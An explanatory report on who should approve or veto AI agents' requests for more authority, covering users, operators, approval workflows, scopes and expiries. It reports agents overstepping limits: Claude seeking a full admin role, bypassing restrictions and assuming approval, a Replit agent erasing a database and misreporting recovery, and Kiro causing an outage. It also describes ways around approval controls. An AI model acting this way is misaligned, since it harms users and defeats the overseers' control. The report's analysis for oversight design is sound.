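# Who should hold veto power over an AI agent's requests to expand its own authority

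## What it means for an AI agent to ask for more authority

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited supervision. A person might ask one to book a trip, repair a piece of software or set up an account for a new colleague. The agent works out the steps, calls other programs to carry them out, and reads the results before choosing what to do next. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, lists the usual components as a large language model and the external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflow around it. Some agents also create further agents to handle parts of the job.

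An agent's authority is the set of actions it may take, on which data and systems, up to what limit and for how long. Somebody has to set that authority before the work starts, but Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a user cannot list every permission in advance, because new sub-goals emerge and outside conditions change while the agent works. Agents therefore reach the limits of their authority during ordinary tasks. A request for more authority is a request to act beyond those limits, either once or on an ongoing basis. The approver is the person or program that decides on the request, and a veto is the power to make a binding refusal.

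Several parties have some claim to the veto. The end user gave the agent its task. The operator, often called the "deployer" in law, is the organisation that configured the agent and put it into use. The model developer trained the model the agent runs on. An independent party, such as an auditor, certifier or regulator, does not make, deploy or use the agent. The service owner controls the website, account system or data the agent is trying to reach, and can often refuse it access whatever the others decide.

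The running example is a real case from August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company, which makes the Claude models. Someone asked Claude, working as a coding agent, to arrange read-only billing access, which lets a person view invoices but not change anything. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the whole account. An automated reviewer, a program that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, caught the mismatch between the task and the role. Anthropic does not report who was to hold the role or why Claude chose it. Claude may have done so simply because a broad role is often the quickest way to clear an access error.

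### How an agent's authority can grow

Administrative control is one of many kinds of authority an agent might ask for. The table shows the main kinds of expansion, each with a request the billing agent might make.

| Kind of expansion | What the billing agent might ask for |
|---|---|
| A new tool | A connection to the company's accounting software |
| Wider access to data | Contracts and payroll records as well as invoices |
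| A higher spending limit | Permission to buy a paid reporting add-on |
| A longer grant | Access for three months, where the first grant ran for a day |
| Passing authority to another agent | A second agent that downloads invoices under the same login |
| Editing its own settings | A change to the file that lists what it may do without asking |

Some requests for more authority are much easier to judge than others. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent turns to a human when the chance of success falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds the agent's autonomous spending limit. Checking the cost means comparing two sums, but someone or something has to estimate the chance of success.

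Whether a request for data counts as asking for more authority depends more on its purpose. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, meaning they went beyond the day's stated goals. Some were unrequested acts, such as telephoning the airport when the task did not call for it, and others were unrequested reading, such as looking through the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The bank example is easy to approve because it sounds helpful.

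Requests for more time are simpler to administer. In Microsoft's Entra system, which manages permissions inside an organisation, the holder of an expiring role can ask to extend it, but only two classes of senior administrator can approve the request.

Delegation and self-editing deserve more suspicion than the rest, because they weaken the checks on everything that follows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, set delegations to expire, and record the chain of grants. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that applies a similar idea. By default, its coding agents can edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions and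 remove the requirement to ask.

### The life of a request

Suppose the billing agent had begun with permission only to read the account's list of users. It tries to open the billing records, and the service refuses access. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, the server should return an "insufficient_scope" error that lists the permissions the operation needs. The agent's software should then request a new access token covering the missing permissions and all those it had requested before. This spares people repeated prompts, but authority accumulates because the procedure never removes permissions the agent has stopped using.

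The request now goes to an approver, and the agent should wait. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that suspends the agent, registers the request as pending, and notifies a person, a more authorised agent or an outside workflow. Work resumes only when the response arrives. The information the approver receives matters as much as the pause. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* has the agent prepare an exact statement of the intended operation, its targets, values and timing, and the conditions the agent assumes. For the billing task, the statement would give the role, its permissions, the account, who will hold the role and for how many hours.

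Organisations already handle requests for more authority from their human staff. In Microsoft's approval workflow for privileged roles, a request includes a justification and a duration, and the first named approver to respond decides it. Nobody may approve their own request, and a service principal, the identity under which a program runs, may not approve any request. The rule against self-approval needs to be extended for agents, because an agent that can create a second agent could otherwise have it approve the request.

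If the approver agrees, the system issues a grant with a scope and an expiry. The sample approval in the UT Austin lecture lasts fifteen minutes and can be used once. Software must then enforce the grant by checking each action against it before the action takes effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes which agent is calling, from authorisation, which establishes whether it may take a particular action for a particular person and task. An agent can therefore hold a valid credential but lack the authority to use it as it proposes. The software must also repeat the check, because if it checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit what the Australian Signals Directorate calls a stale "allow" decision.

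Finally, a log records who approved what, under which conditions, and what actually changed. The agent should not be able to write to that log, and its own account of events is no substitute for it.

### What an approval covers

An approver who had said yes to "set up billing access" would have approved the administrative role without knowing it. An approval therefore has to name the exact action. This failure is common in deployed software. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined seventeen security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In twelve of them, the approval did not cover what the agent went on to do, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. As a simple example, an agent might use an approval to update support ticket 42 to update ticket 99.

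In the other five advisories, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script. The approver judges a request based on the state of things at the time of review, so that state matters too. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a demonstration with live models. One session read a file and queued a change for approval. A second session obtained its own approval and saved a newer version. When the system released the first session's change, it rechecked the identity, file path, operation type and permissions version, but not the file version, and overwrote the newer work. The same problem could arise with billing roles if an administrator added powers to a role between the review and the grant.

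The remedy is to check the approval again at the moment of execution. In a set of coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval for twelve releases to a live system after the agents had prepared them. All twelve went through when the software checked only whether the target had changed, but none did when it checked the approval as part of the write. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to operations of about 50 milliseconds, so computing time is not a serious objection. The main burden is on people, who must review the action again whenever something material changes.

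Under the European rules on "dynamic linking", which the United Kingdom retains in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the code that authorises an electronic payment is valid only for one amount and one payee. Changing either invalidates the code, so the payment needs a new one.

An unanswered request should not count as approval. Agents often run unattended, so treating silence as a yes would give them the most authority when the fewest people are watching, and anyone who hijacked an agent could time its requests for those hours. Microsoft's workflow gives approvers 24 hours, after which the person asking must submit a new request. The UT Austin lecture applies the same principle to agents, which may never take an operator's unavailability as permission. Recital 32 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, reproduced in ISW Legal's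 *GDPR Recitals*, similarly excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as forms of consent. The recital concerns personal data and does not govern agents' permissions in general, but the reasoning carries over. Requiring an explicit answer will sometimes stall work, but an operator who cannot tolerate the delay can decide in advance which actions need no fresh approval.

### Single requests, standing rules and ceilings

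A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow a whole class of actions, forbid it, or require the agent to ask each time. A ceiling is a limit that no lower-level approval can lift. In the billing case, an approver deciding a single request would consider whether to grant this role on this account. A standing rule might let the agent assign read-only roles and require it to ask about any other. A ceiling might forbid any agent to grant administrative control of the whole account, whoever asks.

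*Trident* (2026) describes a design that keeps the three apart. When an action falls outside the rules for the current task, the user can approve that exact action once, and the system will ask again if the agent proposes it a second time. The user can instead request an amendment to the rules, such as permission to pay a named vendor for this task. A root policy overrides both. The system refuses anything that breaks this policy without offering the user a chance to approve it, so whoever writes the policy holds a veto that the user cannot undo.

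Commercial products mix these levels more loosely. Of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues examined as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, 14 let users write rules, and 16 let them set boundaries such as permitted folders. A boundary that the same user can widen with one click is a weak ceiling, and Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" clicks steadily widen boundaries, with no principled way to narrow them again. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one standing rule allowing shell commands by June 2026. Claude Code also has "hard denies", actions that its automated reviewer should never approve, but a user can still run such a command personally or switch to another mode. Whoever writes the rules and chooses the defaults therefore holds much of the power over an agent's authority before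 any request arrives.

### When a refusal holds

A veto over requests works only if the agent asks. In the billing case, Claude tried to take the administrative role without asking, and the reviewer stopped it because the check applied to the action itself, whether or not Claude asked. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 posts from Reddit forums and identified 4,367 in which users described an agent mishandling delegated work. Some of these agents exceeded the requested scope or took consequential actions without approval. People post about what annoys them, so the figures don't give a failure rate, as Mittal and colleagues acknowledge, but such failures plainly happen in ordinary use. Agents also sometimes work around a refusal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude bypassing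 restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.

A refusal must also limit what the agent can do. The UT Austin lecture opens with an incident from July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database belonging to the business community SaaStr, with records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent had been told repeatedly to freeze the code, but nothing enforced those instructions, and its credentials still gave it access to the live system. It then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data.

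An agent may be able to get around even a refusal enforced in code. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, observes that an agent barred from an action but allowed to send email could persuade a person to take the action for it.

### The parties and the four tests

The same white paper gave an early list of the parties involved with an agent: the model developer, the "system deployer" who builds and runs the system on top of the model, and the user who starts the agent and gives it goals. To show how their responsibilities overlap, Shavit and colleagues imagined a user outside Japan who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer could have required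 explicit approval before the agent acted. The user could have declined to delegate purchasing, and the airline, here the service owner, could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and in the worst case the blame falls on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

Later work by Surapani and colleagues instead arranges authority in layers, with the human user at the top as the source of legitimate authority, followed by the operator, and then the agents and their tools. Their scheme has no layer for the model developer, and it allows the operator's policy to prohibit what a user requests. The literature therefore disagrees about who belongs in the hierarchy, as well as whose refusal should prevail. One organisation can also hold several roles. In the billing case, Anthropic had trained the model and was running the agent on its own work, and no dispute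 over the veto arose. In a customer's company, with an outside cloud provider, the same request would involve at least four organisations or people with different knowledge and interests.

Four tests help in choosing who should hold the veto. Competence is the ability to tell a bad request from a good one with the information available at the time. Incentives are what the approver stands to gain from a yes and lose from a mistake. Liability is the duty to answer in law, and to pay, when an approved request does harm. Legitimacy is the right to grant or refuse the authority, which depends on whose money, data and systems the agent would touch. Different people may pass different tests. For example, an employee who wants to see the invoices may have every right to ask without knowing what an administrative role permits. The cloud provider knows what the role permits but not why anyone wants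 it.

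## The case for the end user

The first argument for giving the end user the veto is that the user bears the loss when something goes wrong. In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse struck a deal with a buyer and gave out Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about any of this, and although Meta got some bad publicity, he was the one with a stranger outside his house.

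Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authorisation it already had. Even if Robb had at some point agreed to let Muse arrange sales, he had good reason to want to be asked again before it gave out his address, because only the user knows what the instruction was supposed to cover. Meta could not have known whether he lived alone, would be at home that night, or preferred to meet buyers somewhere else.

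A user's veto over an agent's access to personal data has to come before the agent gets that access. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, quoted by Sataua, points out that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history almost at once. The user can withdraw the access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

### Why one policy does not suit every user

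In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) argue against relying on "product-level" permissions, which a company sets for everybody, and for "user-level" ones, which can differ from person to person. They imagine a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule gets in the way of someone who books through a specialist travel service but is too permissive for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport, even with an airline, and no rewording would satisfy both.

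In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues surveyed about 200 American adults on which data they would let an AI assistant share. Nearly everyone was willing to share their music listening history, but participants split almost evenly on account credentials. A company could therefore set a default for music history that suits most users, while any single default for credentials would be wrong for about half of them.

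The argument is weaker when an agent serves many people at once. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, whose users have different goals. If one customer could decide what the agent was allowed to do, that customer could use it against the others. The end user's claim is strongest for a personal agent that handles the user's own money, messages and files.

### How consumer agents ask

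Payments come closest to a full user veto. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 for its "dots" agents, which work in the background on a user's errands. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before each purchase the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed.

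A seller can refuse an agent's purchase even if the user has approved it. United Airlines said in the same week that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon, which has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, stops agents from buying on its site. OpenAI also expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or periods. Users would then write standing rules and no longer see each purchase beforehand.

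Users can already set standing rules for which websites an agent may visit. In the cloud browser of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, the default is "Always ask", according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. Users can switch to "Auto approve", under which ChatGPT checks each site for relevance and risk, or to "Always allow", which OpenAI discourages. They can also allow or block individual sites. Consequential actions, such as purchases, need separate confirmation under every setting.

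Agents usually hand control back to the user when a password is needed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a mode, since withdrawn, that paused at a login page, asked the user to take over the browser, and took no screenshots while the user typed. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the newer cloud browser provides a secure sign-in form instead. Handovers sometimes fail for technical reasons. The MacStories reviewer was asked to take over but could not because the interface had frozen.

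OpenAI has also changed which actions the user may approve and which are banned outright. In an earlier version of the cloud browser instructions, the agent could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so a task that needed either one stopped. Users had no say in that limit or in OpenAI's decision to lift the ban on signing in, because they can veto only what the company chooses to ask them about.

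Defaults matter for the same reason. In the side panel of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the browser agent starts in "Automatically approve" mode. An automated reviewer checks each action, and the agent goes back to asking the user at every step if its actions keep getting blocked, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. When a user first opens Claude's separate built-in browser, Anthropic offers to import existing sign-ins site by site, with every site selected by default. A user who accepts without reading gives the agent access to all of them.

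Users can withdraw access fairly easily in ChatGPT's cloud browser. Notebookcheck explains that clearing the browser data for one site signs the user out there, and ChatGPT has to ask for a new sign-in on the next task.

### How much control users have in practice

Michael and Roesner tested whether such settings do what they appear to do. In May and June 2026, they set up five commercial agents with new accounts, granted each a few permissions where they could, and assigned tasks such as drafting an email. They repeated the tasks under every available setting, then revoked the permissions and tried again.

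| Agent | Control offered to the user | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for each action that needed permission | No way to approve in advance or turn the prompts off |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | None | The agent opened Gmail in its remote browser without asking |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Prompts, with optional automated review | Review was off at first, and when on it covered every tool in the session |
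| Claude, chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | "Needs approval" sometimes led to no request |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts for access to folders | The user could not withdraw a folder permission inside the app |

ChatGPT's agent mode is the clearest failure because users could not set any rules. OpenAI described confirmations for "high-impact actions" in that mode, but users could not choose which actions qualified. The mode has been discontinued, and its successor has the website settings described above.

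The Claude result is more troubling because the user had selected "Needs approval" for email drafts, yet Claude created one without asking. The browser's log showed that the system had marked the request as needing no approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but users could rule out such inferences only by blocking or disconnecting the tool.

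In Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, but an old session kept them, and anyone could reopen it from the app's history. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could remove permissions permanently only through the operating system's controls or by uninstalling the app. They studied closed products from outside over a few weeks, so some of these faults may already be fixed. Their broader criticism will probably last longer: companies offer either constant prompts, which wear people down until they grant too much, or an automated reviewer that users can barely see or control.

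Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 designs for user-level permissions published between 2024 and 2026, and compared how each lets users state a rule, converts it into a form a program can apply, and enforces it. Three aims recur, though no design fully achieves all of them: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time.

Twelve of the designs try to reduce the user's work. Six let people write rules in ordinary language, while five predict the rules from the task or its context instead of asking for them. Only six of the 21 clearly let a user change or revoke a permission later, which is surprising for systems meant to put users in charge. The commercial products, except Cowork, did better on this point.

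### Predicting the user's answer

The remaining design of the twelve, by Wu and colleagues, uses a person's past answers to permission requests to predict their future ones. They recruited 205 adults in the United States to train an imaginary future assistant, and discarded two invalid responses. Each participant saw 20 permission questions from areas such as entertainment, travel and finance. For each piece of data, they could choose to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it did not need.

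People were fairly consistent within a given context. About 85% of participants gave the same yes or no to every request about entertainment, and about as many did so for smart-home devices, but only 32% to 44% did in shopping, finance and travel. Past answers are therefore a poorer guide to a user's decisions in the areas where mistakes are most serious.

The prediction system combines two methods. A language model reads the user's earlier decisions, along with their age range, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations, finds people whose past answers were similar and suggests what they would have decided. The combined system matched the user's answer 85.1% of the time. It would have approved 15.2% of the requests that users had refused.

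When the system answered only if it was highly confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. Without any history of the user's decisions, accuracy fell to 66.9%. Approving every request would have scored slightly higher, because 69.3% of the answers in the test data were yes, but it would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private. With a history of just one to four earlier queries, the system's accuracy reached 77.7%.

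These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Wu and colleagues scored it only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up fewer than half of the total. They left out the cases in which people wanted the assistant to ask again, which are likely to be harder. Accuracy for payment details was 59.1%, though most of the errors were refusals of requests that the user would have allowed. Those errors take up some of the user's time but don't disclose any information.

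### Whether a predicted yes is the user's decision

There is a reasonable case for letting a system act on a user's earlier answers. A participant who answered "always share" was asking for automation, and a system that follows that answer in a similar case is doing what the person wanted. The realistic alternative is a long run of prompts that people answer without much thought. Wu and colleagues would have the system send uncertain cases back to the user and let people revoke decisions, as a good human assistant would.

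Someone who writes a standing rule can read it and see roughly what it covers, but a prediction can cover requests the person has never considered, and it is based partly on other people's answers. Two new users who have said nothing about their passports might get different treatment because one is older or has a degree. The operator or the model developer will normally set the confidence threshold, which determines how many requests go through without asking the user, so they would hold part of the user's veto.

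The system also learns from choices that were not always in the user's interest, since no participant got every permission right. Participants overshared much more often than they withheld something the task needed, so a system that imitated them perfectly would overshare too.

A predicted yes is a guess about the user's decision. It can replace that decision when the user has switched prediction on, can see what it approved, and can undo the result, as with a calendar entry. It should not replace the decision to give out a home address, which nobody can undo. A predicted no is much safer, because a user who disagrees can overrule it and loses only a little time. On this view, the software could freely refuse or ask on the user's behalf, but approve only within limits the user has chosen.

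### Requests worded as consequences

A common objection to the user's veto is that most people cannot understand what an agent is asking for. In the billing case, someone who only wanted to look at invoices would have learned little from the name of a cloud role. The usual reply is that the request should describe what approval would allow. Almost anyone can decide whether to approve a request that says, "This would let the holder delete the company's data and remove other people's access."

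Some products already do this. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that before ChatGPT shares sensitive information, it states what it will share, where the information will go and why. It asks for approval just before sending, even if the user has already approved the website or the task, and instructions on a website cannot count as approval. A question like this, asked at the right moment, would have met Robb's complaint.

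Users can also write permissions themselves in plain language. In *AC4A*, a system by Sharma and Grossman (2026), a person can write that the agent may see the calendar for July. The software turns the sentence into a formal permission, which the person reviews before it takes effect. If the agent hits a limit, the screen shows what further access it would need. Revocation is harder to follow because permissions can overlap, and the user has to keep track of whether removing one leaves the same data open under another.

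*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested rules worded in terms of consequences on people outside the software industry. One group of 35 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four things an agent might do: spend money, send or publish information, delete something, and read private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action one by one. Clear wording seems to help people understand a request without making them willing to commit to an answer in advance. The four categories were also broad, and a person might sensibly want to allow a taxi fare but refuse a lounge pass, even though both count as spending money.

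Somebody must also translate the technical request correctly. The same study presents a classifier, a language model that reads a tool's description and assigns the tool to categories of consequence. On 100 tools it had not seen before, it agreed with human reviewers about the main action 90% of the time, but in a simulation of "never" rules it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked. It also judged each tool by its description rather than by the particular call, and the tests did not include tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. Plain wording therefore moves the technical judgement to whoever writes the translation, and the user can decide well only if that party is competent and honest.

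### Children, dependent adults and shared accounts

So far the end user has been one capable adult who gives the task, pays for it and owns the data, but these are often different people. A child may give an agent a task that a parent pays for, and there is little evidence on how children would handle the agent's requests for more authority. ChatGPT Wallet is open only to people aged 18 and over, and both user studies recruited only adults. The sensible starting point is for a parent to hold the veto over spending and over sending a child's details to strangers. Parents seem wary of sharing such details, as participants in the study by Wu and colleagues withheld a child's name in 65.1% of requests for it.

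Giving a carer the whole veto would take too much control from a dependent adult. A man with early dementia might want his daughter to check large payments but still want the power to refuse an agent access to his letters. Letting either of them refuse a request, and requiring both to approve large payments, would protect him from scams without taking away his say. A fingerprint check alone cannot do this, because it confirms that he touched the phone but not that he understood what he was approving.

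Shared accounts raise a similar problem in households. OpenAI's *Unrecognized ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges* tells customers that an unfamiliar charge may come from a family member who had access to the card. The person who can approve a purchase may therefore not be the person who pays for it. Research offers little help, since only one of the 21 designs Michael and Roesner surveyed considers malicious users in a setting with several users or agents. At a minimum, payment approvals should go to the cardholder, and each household member should have their own profile and permissions.

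Even separate profiles leave out people who never use the agent. If Robb had lived with flatmates, Muse would have given out their address too. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International asks what happens to "your family's data, or your employer's data" when someone connects an agent to an inbox or a calendar. A user can refuse a request on behalf of these people but has a much weaker claim to approve one. That claim is weakest at work, where the employee who assigns the task usually owns none of the files the agent will open.

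## The case for the operator who deploys the agent

A company that gives its staff an agent usually owns the files the agent will open. It also chose the agent's tools, signed the contracts with the software suppliers, and has legal duties to the people whose data it holds. It is therefore often both the operator and the service owner. An employee has no right to open the payroll just because they want to see it, and neither does an agent working for them.

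The company can also bring together knowledge that nobody else has. In the billing case, a finance manager could have said who needed to see the invoices, and a cloud engineer could have found a role that allowed only that. The company can include both people in one approval process, train them, and pay them for their time. A model developer with thousands of business customers cannot know how each one organises its accounts.

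The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol accept much of this argument. They consider user consent ideal for consumer applications, where people decide who sees their own data. But they argue that employees should not have to understand the authorisation details of every service their employer uses. If each employee consents separately, the security team cannot apply one policy and has to withdraw access service by service when someone leaves.

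### What the configuration decides

Past failures also suggest that the operator's choices matter a great deal. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into twelve kinds of failure. A person took part in each step in 453 of them, and the agent took the lead in the other 242. All twelve kinds occurred in both groups. What people could see, stop or undo when something went wrong depended critically on how the agent was set up, not only on the model.

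A journalist asked an OpenAI agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. An agent that could only report back would have given him a list. Separately, a coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. It used an access token that was meant for managing internet domains but also allowed deletion. Nobody can veto an action in nine seconds, so the decision that mattered was giving the token that permission.

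An approval step can also be missing where it is needed. At a financial services firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by wording the request as routine administration. The firm had no approval step between the request and the export, and its log recorded the operation only after the data had left.

Public databases favour severe incidents and consumer products, so the counts cannot show how often agents fail. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also compared different incidents rather than running the same task under different settings. The incidents in which the agent took the lead are mostly recent, so some of the differences may come from newer technology. Still, a better model alone would probably not have helped PocketOS as much as a narrower token. The finding shows that operators have a lot of power over what an agent can do, but some of these incidents happened because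 operators used that power badly.

### An identity for each agent

In a large organisation, control over requests begins with giving each agent its own identity, the account it uses to sign in. Microsoft's system for this, Entra Agent ID, became generally available in May 2026, according to the company's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*. In an example from Microsoft, a company runs five sales assistants, one each for North America, South America, large customers, small businesses and startups. Each has its own identity, but all come from one template, called a blueprint, so an administrator can apply a policy to all of them at once.

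An agent without its own identity has to use someone else's. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug, and Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access. Changes to live systems normally needed sign-off from two people, but the inherited access let Kiro bypass that rule. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The two-person rule was a sensible veto, but Amazon had tied it to the engineer's account instead of to the action. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that Amazon tightened its review requirements only after the outage.

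Entra also assigns people to each agent. Microsoft separates the technical work from responsibility for the agent's purpose and requires every agent to have at least one sponsor. The table shows these people's roles in a request for more authority.

| Role | Part in a request |
|---|---|
| Owner | Sets up and runs the agent, including its credentials, and can request access for it |
| Sponsor | Answers for the agent's purpose and can request or renew its access, but has no technical control over it |
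| Manager | Can request access for the agents that report to them |
| Approver | Accepts or refuses the request |
| Administrator | Writes the policy that says who may ask, who approves and when access ends |

### Scopes and administrator consent

A scope is a named permission, such as "files:write" in an example from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). When a server refuses an agent that lacks a scope, the agent's software asks an authorisation server for it, and that server grants or refuses the request. An agent acting for a user should make this request, while one acting on its own behalf may give up instead. The software should retry only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

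These rules bind only operators who choose to use them, because authorisation is optional in the protocol. They also do not specify who decides at the authorisation server.

In Microsoft's system, who can approve an agent's request depends on the kind of permission. A delegated permission lets an agent act for one person, within that person's own access. If Alice wants an agent to schedule her meetings, she can consent, and the agent can then manage only her calendar. An application permission lets an agent work across the whole organisation without acting for a particular user, and only an administrator can grant it. For example, an agent that draws organisation charts might get permission to read every employee's profile.

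Microsoft does not let anyone, even an administrator, give an agent the power to edit all user accounts or make it a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in the system. It also blocks the permission to create new agent identities, which removes one way an agent could create its own approver. These limits are ceilings in the sense used earlier, and they mean that the operator cannot approve a permission that Microsoft, its supplier, has vetoed.

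The ceilings leave a lot for the administrator to judge. Compass Security (2026), a security testing firm, tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent and succeeded with 944, including six that it classes as dangerous. Agents can also be given roles such as Billing Administrator, which allows far more than reading invoices, and Customer LockBox Access Approver, which decides whether Microsoft's support engineers may see the customer's data. An organisation could therefore make an agent the approver of other people's requests. An administrator who assumes that Microsoft has removed every risky option will approve some bad ones.

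### Approval by the owner of the system

An administrator can give an agent a permission directly, but Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that such grants bypass any approval process and last indefinitely. It recommends using an access package instead, which is a bundle of permissions with its own rules for approval and expiry. The agent can request a package through software, or its sponsor can request one on its behalf.

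According to Microsoft, a package can require one, two or three stages of approval. A company could send a request for payroll data first to the head of the department using the agent, then the head of payroll, and finally the security team. The head of payroll is the important addition because that person knows what the records contain and who has a reason to see them. Microsoft says administrators can also let a delegated manager write a package's rules, so the payroll department could decide who may ask and who must approve. The software doesn't require any of this, and a company can instead name one busy IT manager as the approver for everything.

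Access through a package is temporary. Before it expires, the sponsor gets a notice and can request an extension if the policy allows one. The extension may require new approvals. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access. This is a good default because companies tend to forget about agents once a project ends.

An expiry date on a permission does not prevent dangerous actions before that date. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a live database, using a broad permission that its user granted three hours earlier. The deletion goes ahead because the permission is still valid. The Model Context Protocol gives the server no standard way to ask whether the user is still there. WorkOS sells login software and has an interest in pointing this out, but the gap is real, and operators have to fill it by requiring a fresh approval for each destructive action.

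Having different people make and approve requests protects against both fraud and enthusiasm. A sponsor who wants a project to succeed will tend to see every request as reasonable, so the approver should come from outside the project and not report to the sponsor.

Current tools make this harder than it should be. Microsoft acknowledges that Entra's usual procedure for requesting administrator consent does not work correctly when an agent makes the request, and tells users to contact their administrator instead. A company that follows this advice may settle requests by email or in conversation, with no record of the reasons. Entra's audit logs also do not distinguish agents from other programs or users by default, so an investigator has to look up each identity to find out which actions an agent took.

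### Central control and the employee's consent

A newer extension to the Model Context Protocol moves the whole decision to the operator. Administrators decide once which groups of staff may connect to which services. When an employee signs in, the company's login system, called an identity provider, gives the agent's software a signed statement of who the employee is. The software exchanges this for a token from each approved service, and the employee never sees a consent screen.

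Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and services such as Asana, Atlassian and Figma accept it. Anthropic offers it in beta to customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, according to *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*. Companies should find the approach familiar. Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the protocol's authorisation rules mostly apply methods organisations already use to manage access to their other software.

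The extension removes a long series of prompts that few employees were equipped to judge, but it also removes their chance to refuse. An employee who would never have connected an agent to the team's design files may find it connected on the first morning. This trade seems fair for company data, which employees never had the right to withhold, but staff should still be able to disconnect a service they don't need.

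### Two examples of operators' settings

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator that makes the rules but leaves individual decisions to users. The platform lets scientists use coding agents on shared computing clusters and defines three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", it can act but needs approval for riskier steps. At "autopilot", it never asks for approval.

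The platform runs at "approve". The agent must ask before it changes its own configuration and before it submits any job to the cluster. It must ask about jobs even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The operator has good reason to insist on this, because a bad job can waste computing time that other scientists are waiting for.

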